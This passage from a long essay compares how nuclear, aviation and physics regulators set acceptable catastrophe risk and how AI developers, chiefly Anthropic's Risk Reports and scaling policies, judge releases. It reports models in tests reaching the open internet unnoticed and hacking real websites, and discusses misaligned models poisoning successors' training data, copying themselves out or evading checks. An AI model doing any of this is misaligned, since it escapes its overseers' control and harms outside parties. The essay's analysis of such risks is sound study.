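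The rule is now being challenged. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by a government taskforce, recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk, and that a proportionality test replace gross disproportion. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, traces the second recommendation to a court's criticism of gross disproportion as an unjustified addition to the words of the statute. The Prime Minister accepted the principle of all the recommendations, according to the firm's *Unlocking the future*. HSE is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors and has archived the 2001 document, but says it doesn't intend to change the framework's principles.

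The two proposals differ a good deal for Ben. He can vote against a government that sets the standard too high, but he would lose the advantage that gross disproportion gives people at risk when the costs and benefits are close.

### One-tenth of one percent

American law required nuclear regulators to provide "adequate protection" without defining it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) own advisers pressed the agency to state its aims more clearly. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes the proposals that followed. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, suggested that a plant should raise the most exposed neighbour's annual risk of death by no more than 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested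 an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, the level of risk people normally accept in everyday life.

The reactor company General Atomics offered two alternative policies. For an accident with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, one allowed up to 100 cancer deaths and the other only 0.1. Evidence about reactors could not have settled which was right, because the policies differed over how much harm to allow.

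The NRC held two workshops in 1981, with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, and published a draft for public comment in 1982. It began testing a revised version in 1983 and adopted the final policy in 1986. Under that policy, an average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Other accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal was about 5 in 10 million. The NRC set a similar goal of 0.1% for cancer deaths, or about 2 in a million a year.

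This comparison gives a neighbour some reason not to worry, since the plant would barely change their overall risk. It is a weaker answer to someone who asks why they should bear any extra risk. The NRC answered that question by comparing nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity, which also kill people. It considered the benefit to be electricity for society, and its goals are the same for a neighbour who uses none of the plant's power.

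Some of the NRC's choices made the goals easier to meet. Its advisers had proposed limits for the most exposed individual, but the NRC used an average, which can hide a much higher risk to one household. It also left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring that risk, though it promised to do everything necessary to keep it very low. A regulator can honestly leave out a danger it can't measure if it says so, but someone who compares only the measured risk with the goal might wrongly conclude that the plant's total risk is below it.

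Estimates of how many people an accident would kill were very uncertain, so the 1982 draft added a guideline for the reactor itself, that the chance of a large-scale core melt should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Because the guideline applied to each reactor, a country with 100 reactors exactly at that level would average one melt a century. HSE made the same point about Britain, where people face the combined risk from all the plants.

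According to an NRC memorandum, the commissioners later told their staff to state in the policy that the safety goals are "goals" and not limits, so a plant that misses one isn't necessarily breaking the law. The NRC had also dropped a phrase from the 1982 draft saying that societal risks should be "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of the British rule.

In 2026 the NRC proposed removing that principle from its separate rules on radiation doses too. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, the agency argued that people had interpreted the principle as requiring ever lower doses with no reasonable stopping point. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that workers and the public would receive higher doses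 to save the industry money.

### One in a billion flight-hours

Aviation authorities worked backwards from accident statistics. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which uses the same target as the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets out the reasoning in its guidance on aircraft systems. Airliners had once suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. New aircraft should do no worse, so all such failures together should cause at most one serious accident in 10 million hours. The authorities then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the total equally among them:

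1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight-hour for each condition

One in a billion is therefore a share of a larger allowance. A passenger who flew 100 hours a year on an aircraft with 100 such conditions, each fatal and exactly at the limit, would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the same as HSE's benchmark for people living near a new nuclear station.

A working group of manufacturers and regulators helped develop the current US rule, and the Federal Aviation Administration invited public comment before adopting it in 2024. The target doesn't depend on whether the people at risk benefit from flying. Passengers benefit and choose to fly, but the rule sets no separate figure for people on the ground who never fly.

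A manufacturer can't confirm a failure rate below one in a billion per hour by flying the aircraft before it goes on sale, because it would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If three independent channels each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. This calculation is invalid if one fault can disable all three, so the rules also prohibit any single failure from being catastrophic. Once the aircraft enters service, engineers can check their assumptions against millions of hours of flying.

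### A risk to everyone on Earth

Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had no such check. In 1999 they were preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together, and some people feared it might destroy the planet. The most discussed danger was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. If strangelets can be stable and negatively charged, one might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until no ordinary matter was left.

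The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) gave theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets probably can't exist and that the collider would be poorly suited to making them. They also used the Moon as a natural experiment, since it has survived billions of years of being hit by high-energy cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei.

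A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving very fast and might break up before it did any harm, while one made by two colliding beams could be almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. These collisions could produce slow strangelets, which would end up in stars and destroy them in explosions visible as supernovae. Dar and colleagues calculated from the observed number of supernovae that the chance of a catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million. They thought this put the collider's safety beyond reasonable doubt.

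The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004). The world had about six billion people, so a 2 in 100 million chance of killing all of them allows for

6 billion × 2/100 million = 120 expected deaths

No laboratory would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 bystanders. The most cautious bound that Busza and colleagues gave was weaker still, allowing for 60,000 expected deaths. Kent suggested that a risk of no more than 1 in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) a year, or 0.000006 expected deaths a year, would be consistent with existing policy on radiation. He thought there was a respectable case for a far stricter limit, because extinction would also prevent all future lives.

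The disagreement about Gas, the case in which either everyone in California dies or nobody does, reappears here. A risk of 2 in 100 million over ten years is 2 in a billion a year for each person, 500 times lower than the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. An ex ante contractualist who considers people one at a time would find only very weak complaints. Kent gets his 120 expected deaths by adding everyone's risks together.

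HSE's limits for individuals and for large accidents differ in the same way. Its limit for an accident that kills 50 people is a 1 in 5,000 chance a year, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. For an accident that would kill six billion, the same expected toll would mean a limit of about 1 in 600 billion a year, and the bound from Dar and colleagues would be 1,200 times too high. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid for very different kinds of risk, so this calculation shows only how much the limit depends on whether a regulator counts individual risks or total deaths.

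Physicists had two main replies. The first was that the figure of 2 in 100 million was an upper bound based on pessimistic assumptions about strangelets, rather than an estimate, so the real probability could be far lower, or zero. Busza and colleagues revised their paper to say that they were not deciding what upper limit was acceptable or weighing the probability against the severity of the harm, and they relied more on the theoretical arguments. The second reply was that evidence kept accumulating. When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, prepared to start the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, its safety group reported that results from Brookhaven supported the view that such collisions are too hot to make strangelets.

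The first reply is correct, but it concedes Kent's main point, which was that the astronomical bound alone was not reassuring enough. The theoretical arguments add reassurance only to the extent that people trust them, and that trust is a credence that isn't based on accident records. The physicists also had no set standard to meet, because the laboratory hadn't said in advance how low the probability had to be.

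Those who judged the risk weren't entirely disinterested either, since Busza led one of the collider's experiments. As a remedy, another physicist, Francesco Calogero, proposed in 2000 that one team of experts assess the danger as objectively as possible while a red team tries to show that the experiment is dangerous. People outside physics could then at least see whether the safety case had withstood a serious attempt to refute it.

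### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a very low probability is usually the result of an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument fails, multiplied by the chance of that. Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were:

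P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in a million

The overall risk is about a thousand times the stated one, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Reducing the stated risk from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion would barely change the overall risk.

Safety arguments sometimes fail. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a new flight-control function on the 737 MAX if it activated by mistake, so it rated that failure as less than catastrophic. The function contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

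Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?*, identified a flaw in a common argument from the collider debate. The Earth's long survival doesn't show that natural catastrophes are rare, because nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't survived. They avoided this flaw by using the date at which the Earth formed, and still found that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

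A defender of the collider can question the third number in the formula, the 1 in 1,000 risk if the safety argument fails. A failed argument doesn't mean the collider is dangerous, because most things that nobody has proved safe are harmless. If that risk were 1 in a million instead, the total would be only 2 in a billion. This is a fair objection, but somebody still has to choose the number, and the original argument can't help because the number applies only if that argument fails.

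Kent's limit is very hard to meet on this analysis. An argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong can show that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵ only if the risk is below 10⁻¹² even if the argument is wrong. A second argument with the same chance of being wrong would help if it were independent, because both would be wrong only one time in a million. But arguments often share assumptions. The arguments from the Moon and from supernovae, for example, both depend on assumptions about how strangelets behave. If the second argument would be wrong in a tenth of the cases where the first is, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000.

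### Technologies without a failure record

Borrowing a risk limit from another industry is easier than borrowing a risk estimate. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) suggests applying to AI the limits that other industries use for accidents with many deaths, but the limits it cites for accidents that kill 1,000 or more people range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. Anyone who borrows one still has to explain the choice. Even a well-chosen limit is of little use until someone can show that the technology's risk is below it.

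HSE warned readers not to take a calculated nuclear risk of 1 in a million literally, because the analysts might have overlooked something. For safety systems that relied on software, it would not accept a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, because nobody could test all the possible inputs. It also insisted that these systems have a simpler backup that didn't use a computer.

A regulator could set a similar ceiling on claims about the invented release. If the company ran 1,000 trials that resembled real use and none went wrong, it could be 95% confident that p was below about 0.3%. That is low enough to make Ana's complaint against a ban stronger than Ben's against the release, since p only has to be below 0.99%. But the company would need far more evidence to claim that p was 1 in a million.

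When a probability is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the harmful event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. This would be as restrictive as maximin if used to decide whether to release a technology. It makes more sense for planning safeguards, because an emergency plan is useful whether the chance of an accident is 0.1% or 5%.

The rule of reasonable practicability also works when p is in dispute. For example, Ana loses 0.05 units from the delay caused by the test that catches 90% of dangerous systems. Ana and Ben would lose 100 units between them in a catastrophe, so the test saves an expected 90p units. That exceeds the loss from delay whenever p is above about 0.056%, as it is throughout the company's range of 0.1% to 5%. Even at 0.03%, the loss from delay would be less than twice the benefit, and the company would struggle to call that grossly disproportionate.

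The formula for flawed arguments also applies here, though the chance of a flaw is likely to be much higher than 1 in 1,000 for a new technology. Suppose the company's safety argument implies that p is 0.1%, but p would be 5% if the argument were wrong. If there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, the overall probability is 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%, and Ana has the stronger complaint. If there is a 20% chance, the overall probability is 0.08% + 1% = 1.08%, and Ben has the stronger complaint. Ben can therefore ask how often the company's earlier safety arguments were wrong, which may be on record even if the technology has never caused a catastrophe.

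## How do AI developers decide that the risk of a release is low enough?

Most developers of frontier AI don't give a probability of catastrophe when they release a system. They test it for dangerous abilities, describe their safeguards, and state in words how much risk they think remains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has documented this kind of judgement in unusual detail. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the models the company had released by 15 July and some that it was using only internally. The report assesses three dangers: that Anthropic's models might be misaligned, that they might dramatically speed up AI research, and that they might help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

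Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. When it releases a new model between reports, it discusses the risk in that model's system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests.

### Eight claims about misalignment

An AI system is misaligned, roughly, if it acts on aims its developers didn't intend and would object to. Anthropic worries that a misaligned model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. The essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how the company argues that this risk is low.

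Anthropic lists the pathways such a catastrophe could take. A model might poison the training data of its successors, for instance, or copy itself onto outside computers. The argument then consists of eight numbered claims. Claim 7 is that the list of pathways is good enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk of somebody making a model misaligned on purpose is low. The others concern misalignment that arises by itself. It may be known or unknown, and the unknown kind may be pervasive, appearing in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. For each kind,

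expected harm = probability that it exists × harm if it exists × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic fills in this formula with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not given | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low for probability and harm together | (see left) | Low |

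Much of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade Anthropic's checks. If so, a model with severe hidden misalignment would probably have left some evidence by now, so the lack of evidence is reassuring. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

This makes the claims less reassuring together than they seem when listed separately. Suppose a catastrophe could happen only if two of them were wrong, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 1% if the claims are independent, but 10% if both are wrong exactly when Claim 1 is.

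### From "very low" to "low"

In an October 2025 pilot report on Anthropic's models, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from misalignment "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's first full Risk Report, in February 2026, also rated it very low. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low, but higher than for earlier models. The August report raised the rating to "low".

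Anthropic repeated its reason in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, where it rated the risk "low rather than very low" because it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the disclosures in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one set of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and on three occasions they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

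Anthropic still thought that its claims, taken at face value, supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it trusted them less. The formula for flawed safety arguments shows why that can be reasonable. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if the argument is sound and 1% if it isn't. If the argument stays the same but the chance that it is flawed rises from 1% to 10%, the overall risk rises from about 0.02% to about 0.11%.

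On that reading, the new rating corrects the estimate. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it made the change out of an abundance of caution, which sounds more like a safety margin added to an estimate of "very low". Ana and Ben would want to know which it is, because anyone who added a further margin might be counting the same uncertainty twice.

The rating for weapons changed because of a gap in Anthropic's filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons failed to cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it then revised its past rating, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The February rating had therefore relied on a protection that was partly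 missing. Ben was entitled to ask about this kind of mistake, since it shows how a company's safety argument can fail without any catastrophe.

### How low is "low"?

Anthropic's policy doesn't define "low" or "very low" as a range of probabilities, and the published accounts of the August argument describe each factor only in words. This is a little surprising, because Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports on its website as documents that "quantify risk".

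Other bodies do define such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10%. Without a definition, two careful readers can take very different things from the table. Consider unknown, pervasive misalignment. One reader might suppose that "very low" means 0.1%, that such misalignment would lead to catastrophe one time in ten, and that the safeguards would fail to prevent a fifth of those catastrophes:

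0.1% × 10% × 20% = 0.002%

Another might suppose 5%, 60% and 40%:

5% × 60% × 40% = 1.2%

The wording fits both readings, which differ by a factor of 600. If the two figures were estimates of p for the invented release, Ana's complaint against a ban would be stronger at the first figure, and Ben's complaint against the release would be stronger at the second.

The rating also combines the probability of harm with its severity, which Ben might want to dispute separately. Anthropic is rating expected harm, so "low" could mean a tiny chance of an enormous disaster or a larger chance of a smaller one.

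The summary of the Mythos 5 system card originally called the alignment risk "low", while the main text called it "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in June. Developers could make the same mistake with numbers, but a reader who found 1% in one place and 0.1% in another would at least know how large the discrepancy was.

People who defend describing risk in words usually argue that a number would be falsely precise. If a company reported a risk of 0.3%, readers might think it could tell 0.3% from 0.2%, and they might keep repeating the figure after forgetting how uncertain it was. Anthropic has acknowledged related limits in its testing. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and in 2024 it judged the science of testing too immature to say exactly how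 large a safety buffer should be.

These are good reasons not to publish a single precise figure, but weaker reasons to publish no figures at all, because a company can give a range. A range of 0.01% to 2% avoids false precision, and Ben could learn from it that the company couldn't rule out a probability at which his complaint is the stronger one. He couldn't learn that from the word "low". Someone has to choose the ends of the range, though, and a company that knows a regulator will look at the upper end has a reason to lower it. But a company can understate the risk in words just as easily, and outsiders would find that harder to detect.

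### Who decides, and what they weigh

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework whose current version took effect on 8 July. Under it, the company's specialists draft each Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

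Anthropic's policy contains no numerical limit on risk. It relies on capability thresholds, such as the ability to give people with a basic scientific education significant help in making weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company has to say whether its models have crossed a threshold, how much risk remains after its safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

Ben could accept that benefits to other people count, as British regulators did for dams and reactors. But those regulators also limited each person's risk, and Anthropic's policy does not. The company may also count its own survival at the frontier as a benefit to the world, on the ground that it can then do safety research and influence policy. That could be true, but the chief executive of almost any company would find it easy to believe that their own company's survival benefits the world.

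Some important decisions don't depend on these ratings. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but delayed general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. Cyberattacks are not among the three dangers in the Risk Report, so a reader who looked only at the ratings would miss one of the clearest cases in which Anthropic gave something up for safety.

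Anthropic can also change the policy easily. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The same company therefore makes the estimate, sets the standard and controls the procedure, the arrangement that worries republicans.

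### Counting only the extra risk

The biggest change came in February 2026, when version 3 stopped describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That wording had implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet the standard. Anthropic now promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do, and recommends more demanding ones for the whole industry.

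In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI think the loss of the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. They add that the old commitment was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. The commitment also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a halt. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a strict one that the company wouldn't follow, and they welcome the Risk Reports, though Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. Mowshowitz is less impressed, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy comes down to trust because the company can change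 its contents at any time.

Anthropic made the change because it thinks that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead, which might make everyone less safe. The policy therefore distinguishes absolute risk, the risk that remains after Anthropic's safeguards, from marginal risk, the risk Anthropic adds to what other companies' systems pose anyway. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. If the industry's risk is high and marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to continue, the company must explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation, and both the board and the Trust must approve.

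Marginal risks can be misleading because they needn't add up to the total. Suppose three companies offer similar systems and together create a 3% probability of catastrophe. If any one withdraws, its customers move to the other two, and the probability falls only to 2.9%. Each company can truthfully say that it adds only 0.1 percentage points, but if all three withdrew, the whole 3% would disappear. No company's own figure looks alarming, but with the stakes of the invented release, 3% is a bad bet even for Ana.

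Ben can't sensibly demand that one company stop if that would raise his total risk from, say, 3% to 3.2%. But he can reject a principle under which every company treats the others' conduct as fixed, because each company's excuse for continuing then depends on the others using the same excuse. A better principle for him would require each company to stop if enough others will stop too.

Anthropic has adopted part of such a principle. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until there is a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to match their protections and to delay until it has. But Anthropic judges whether these conditions hold, and it says that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell.

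### What other companies promised

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted broadly similar frameworks. The versions that Anthropic's main competitors published during 2025 also mostly relied on capability thresholds. Companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two thresholds, High and Critical. An internal advisory group recommended whether the safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leadership decided. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it said so publicly. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 used Critical Capability Levels, and relied on a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) for releasing a model that reached one. Google DeepMind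 warned that one developer's security measures would do society much less good if others didn't adopt them.

Microsoft's February 2025 framework graded models from low to critical and left release decisions to executives or their delegates. Meta's framework, from the same month, based its threshold on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause a catastrophe. That makes the threshold depend on marginal risk, since a model can't uniquely enable what a rival's model already makes possible.

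None of these four companies set a maximum probability of catastrophe. In its framework of August 2025, xAI instead set limits on how often its models misbehave. It wanted them to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. Turning these limits into a probability of catastrophe would require knowing who makes the requests and what they do with the answers. Repeated attempts also weaken the first limit. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have a 64% chance of getting an answer.

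The companies differed most in what they told the public. Publishing test results had become common, but Williams and Freund found in early 2026 that only Anthropic explained in a structured way why it had decided to go ahead. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All four companies took part voluntarily.

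### A sound conclusion from a doubtful argument

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR considers the method questionable but agrees that the risk is low. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* similarly concluded that the February report didn't adequately support what Anthropic said about the risk from automated research.

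A person can consistently accept a conclusion while doubting the argument for it. But for a contractualist, a poor argument doesn't justify an estimate to Ben, even if the estimate is correct. METR's agreement helps to justify it to him, but only to the extent that METR had better grounds than Anthropic gave.

How good those grounds were depended on access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But Ben has to allow for the veto when he reads a favourable review, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

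METR had much more access when it studied automated research. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

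One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI progress to reach double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated the rate of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, with a wide range on either side. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

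A week before the date the Risk Report covers, Anthropic had revised this threshold so that it would not count as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. The company had a real reason, since steady progress gives less cause to expect a runaway acceleration. Mowshowitz still thinks that companies should normally honour a threshold even when crossing it looks harmless, because they will always be tempted to find that the latest crossing doesn't count. Ben has good reason to agree, because a limit gives him little security if the company may redraw it as it gets close.

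The answer also affects whether outsiders must review the full report. The policy requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust did not ask for a review in August. Anthropic invited METR to do one anyway, which counts in its favour, but METR's access depended on the company's goodwill. Anthropic then removed the most important evidence from METR's study before publication, saying that it was proprietary and could help competitors. As a result, readers could not see the evidence that had persuaded METR.

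Mowshowitz had only the public version of the Risk Report, but he could still make specific criticisms of it. He thinks Anthropic's case on context-dependent misalignment amounts mostly to "our experience suggests this". He rejects Claim 6, that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from undiscovered pervasive misalignment, because a company is unlikely to have dealt with a problem it doesn't know about. He also doubts that the list of pathways is good enough, since Anthropic designed its defences with those same pathways in mind, and the defences could do well against them but fail against others.

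His charge that some ratings rest on impressions seems fair, but experience has some value as evidence. Engineers trust a bridge design partly because many similar bridges have stood. Anthropic's experience, though, comes from earlier, less capable models, and it is reassuring only if misalignment in those models would have been noticeable. There is reason to doubt that, because internet access went undetected in the company's own tests.

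### Contesting a word

Ben, or a specialist he trusts, can therefore contest much of what Anthropic published. He can dispute Claim 1, ask for the evidence behind Claim 6, or propose another pathway. This is an advantage over a bare figure of 0.3%, which would leave him with no argument to examine.

Contesting the rating itself is much harder for Ben. METR doubted the method and thought the models might have crossed a threshold, but still agreed that the risk was low. It may well have been right. But if the risk can be rated "low" despite those doubts, Ben needs to know what finding would have made it "moderate", and whether that would have stopped the release. Otherwise the release could go ahead even if he won every argument about the claims.

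A company could answer Ben without claiming to know p, the probability of catastrophe. When it says that the benefits justify the risk, it implies a ceiling on p, even if it never calculates one. In the harsher version of the invented release, a catastrophe would harm each user 500 times as much as the system benefits them, so the ceiling is about 0.2%. The company could publish that figure and its assumptions. Ben could then argue that the stakes are higher, or that people who get no benefit need a lower ceiling. Reviewers with access to the private evidence could say whether it supports a probability below 0.2%, which would be more useful to Ben than knowing whether they would also call the risk "low".

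The company could also give probabilities for the parts of its argument that will later prove right or wrong. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic could have given a probability that it would discover a serious gap in its safeguards within six months, and it would have known the outcome by August. If it made five such forecasts in every Risk Report, outsiders could score fifty forecasts after ten reports, or within about five years at most. Ben couldn't learn the probability of a catastrophe from those results, but he could see whether the company tends to be overconfident about its own defences.

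## What do laws and regulators require developers to estimate and justify?

No major AI law or accord sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) compared the rules of the European Union, China and the United States, and found neither a numerical level of acceptable risk nor a method for checking whether a system meets one. Most current rules let developers set the limit, and differ mainly in who gets to hear their reasons for choosing it.

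| Rule | Who sets the acceptable level | Who receives the reasons | Part for risk bearers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, in advance | The EU's AI Office in full, the public in summary | Optional consultation |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The public and the state | They can read what developers publish |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | The public and the state | They can read what developers publish |
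| Seoul commitments | The developer, with some outside input | The public, with exceptions | Developers say what part the public plays, if any |
| White House Accord | Nobody, on the terms reported so far | An auditor | None reported |

### Europe: reasons for a regulator

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly risks of large-scale harm. The July 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way to show that they have done so. The Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still find a company's assessment inadequate.

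A company that signs the Code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it can give the estimates in words. The Code's text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives "moderate" as an example. Anthropic's "low" would probably be acceptable too.

The company also sets the limit on acceptable risk. It must define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, and justify its claim that these tiers keep the risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that companies must do this in advance, so they can't relax their standards just before a release. This protection is limited, because a company may revise its framework, as Anthropic did shortly before its August report. A company that does so must record how and why it made the change, and show the AI Office the new version within five business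 days.

The Code is more demanding about reasons. By the time of release, the company must normally give the AI Office a report with a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the safety margin it used, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Ben did not know those conditions when he tried to contest the word "low". The margin must account for how accurate similar assessments have been, so a company that once overlooked a gap in its filters would have to allow for that. The report describes the margin separately, so a regulator can avoid adding a second one for the same uncertainty.

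The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. The AI Office could score those forecasts, which would give it some evidence of the company's judgement.

But the company gives this justification to the AI Office, not to Ben. The office sees the whole report, except what national security law requires the company to remove, while the public gets a summary "as necessary". Surveys of lay people appear only in a list of ways to gather information, alongside web searches and market analyses, so a company can comply without consulting anyone at risk.

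One could reply that the AI Office acts for Ben and can judge a technical argument better than he can. This arrangement is reasonable if the office has enough experts to challenge the companies. When the Code came out, its chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Ben also gets some help from independent evaluators, who can publish their findings on a released model. The company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, which is better than relying on it not to use a veto, as METR's reviewers had to.

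### California and New York: publication

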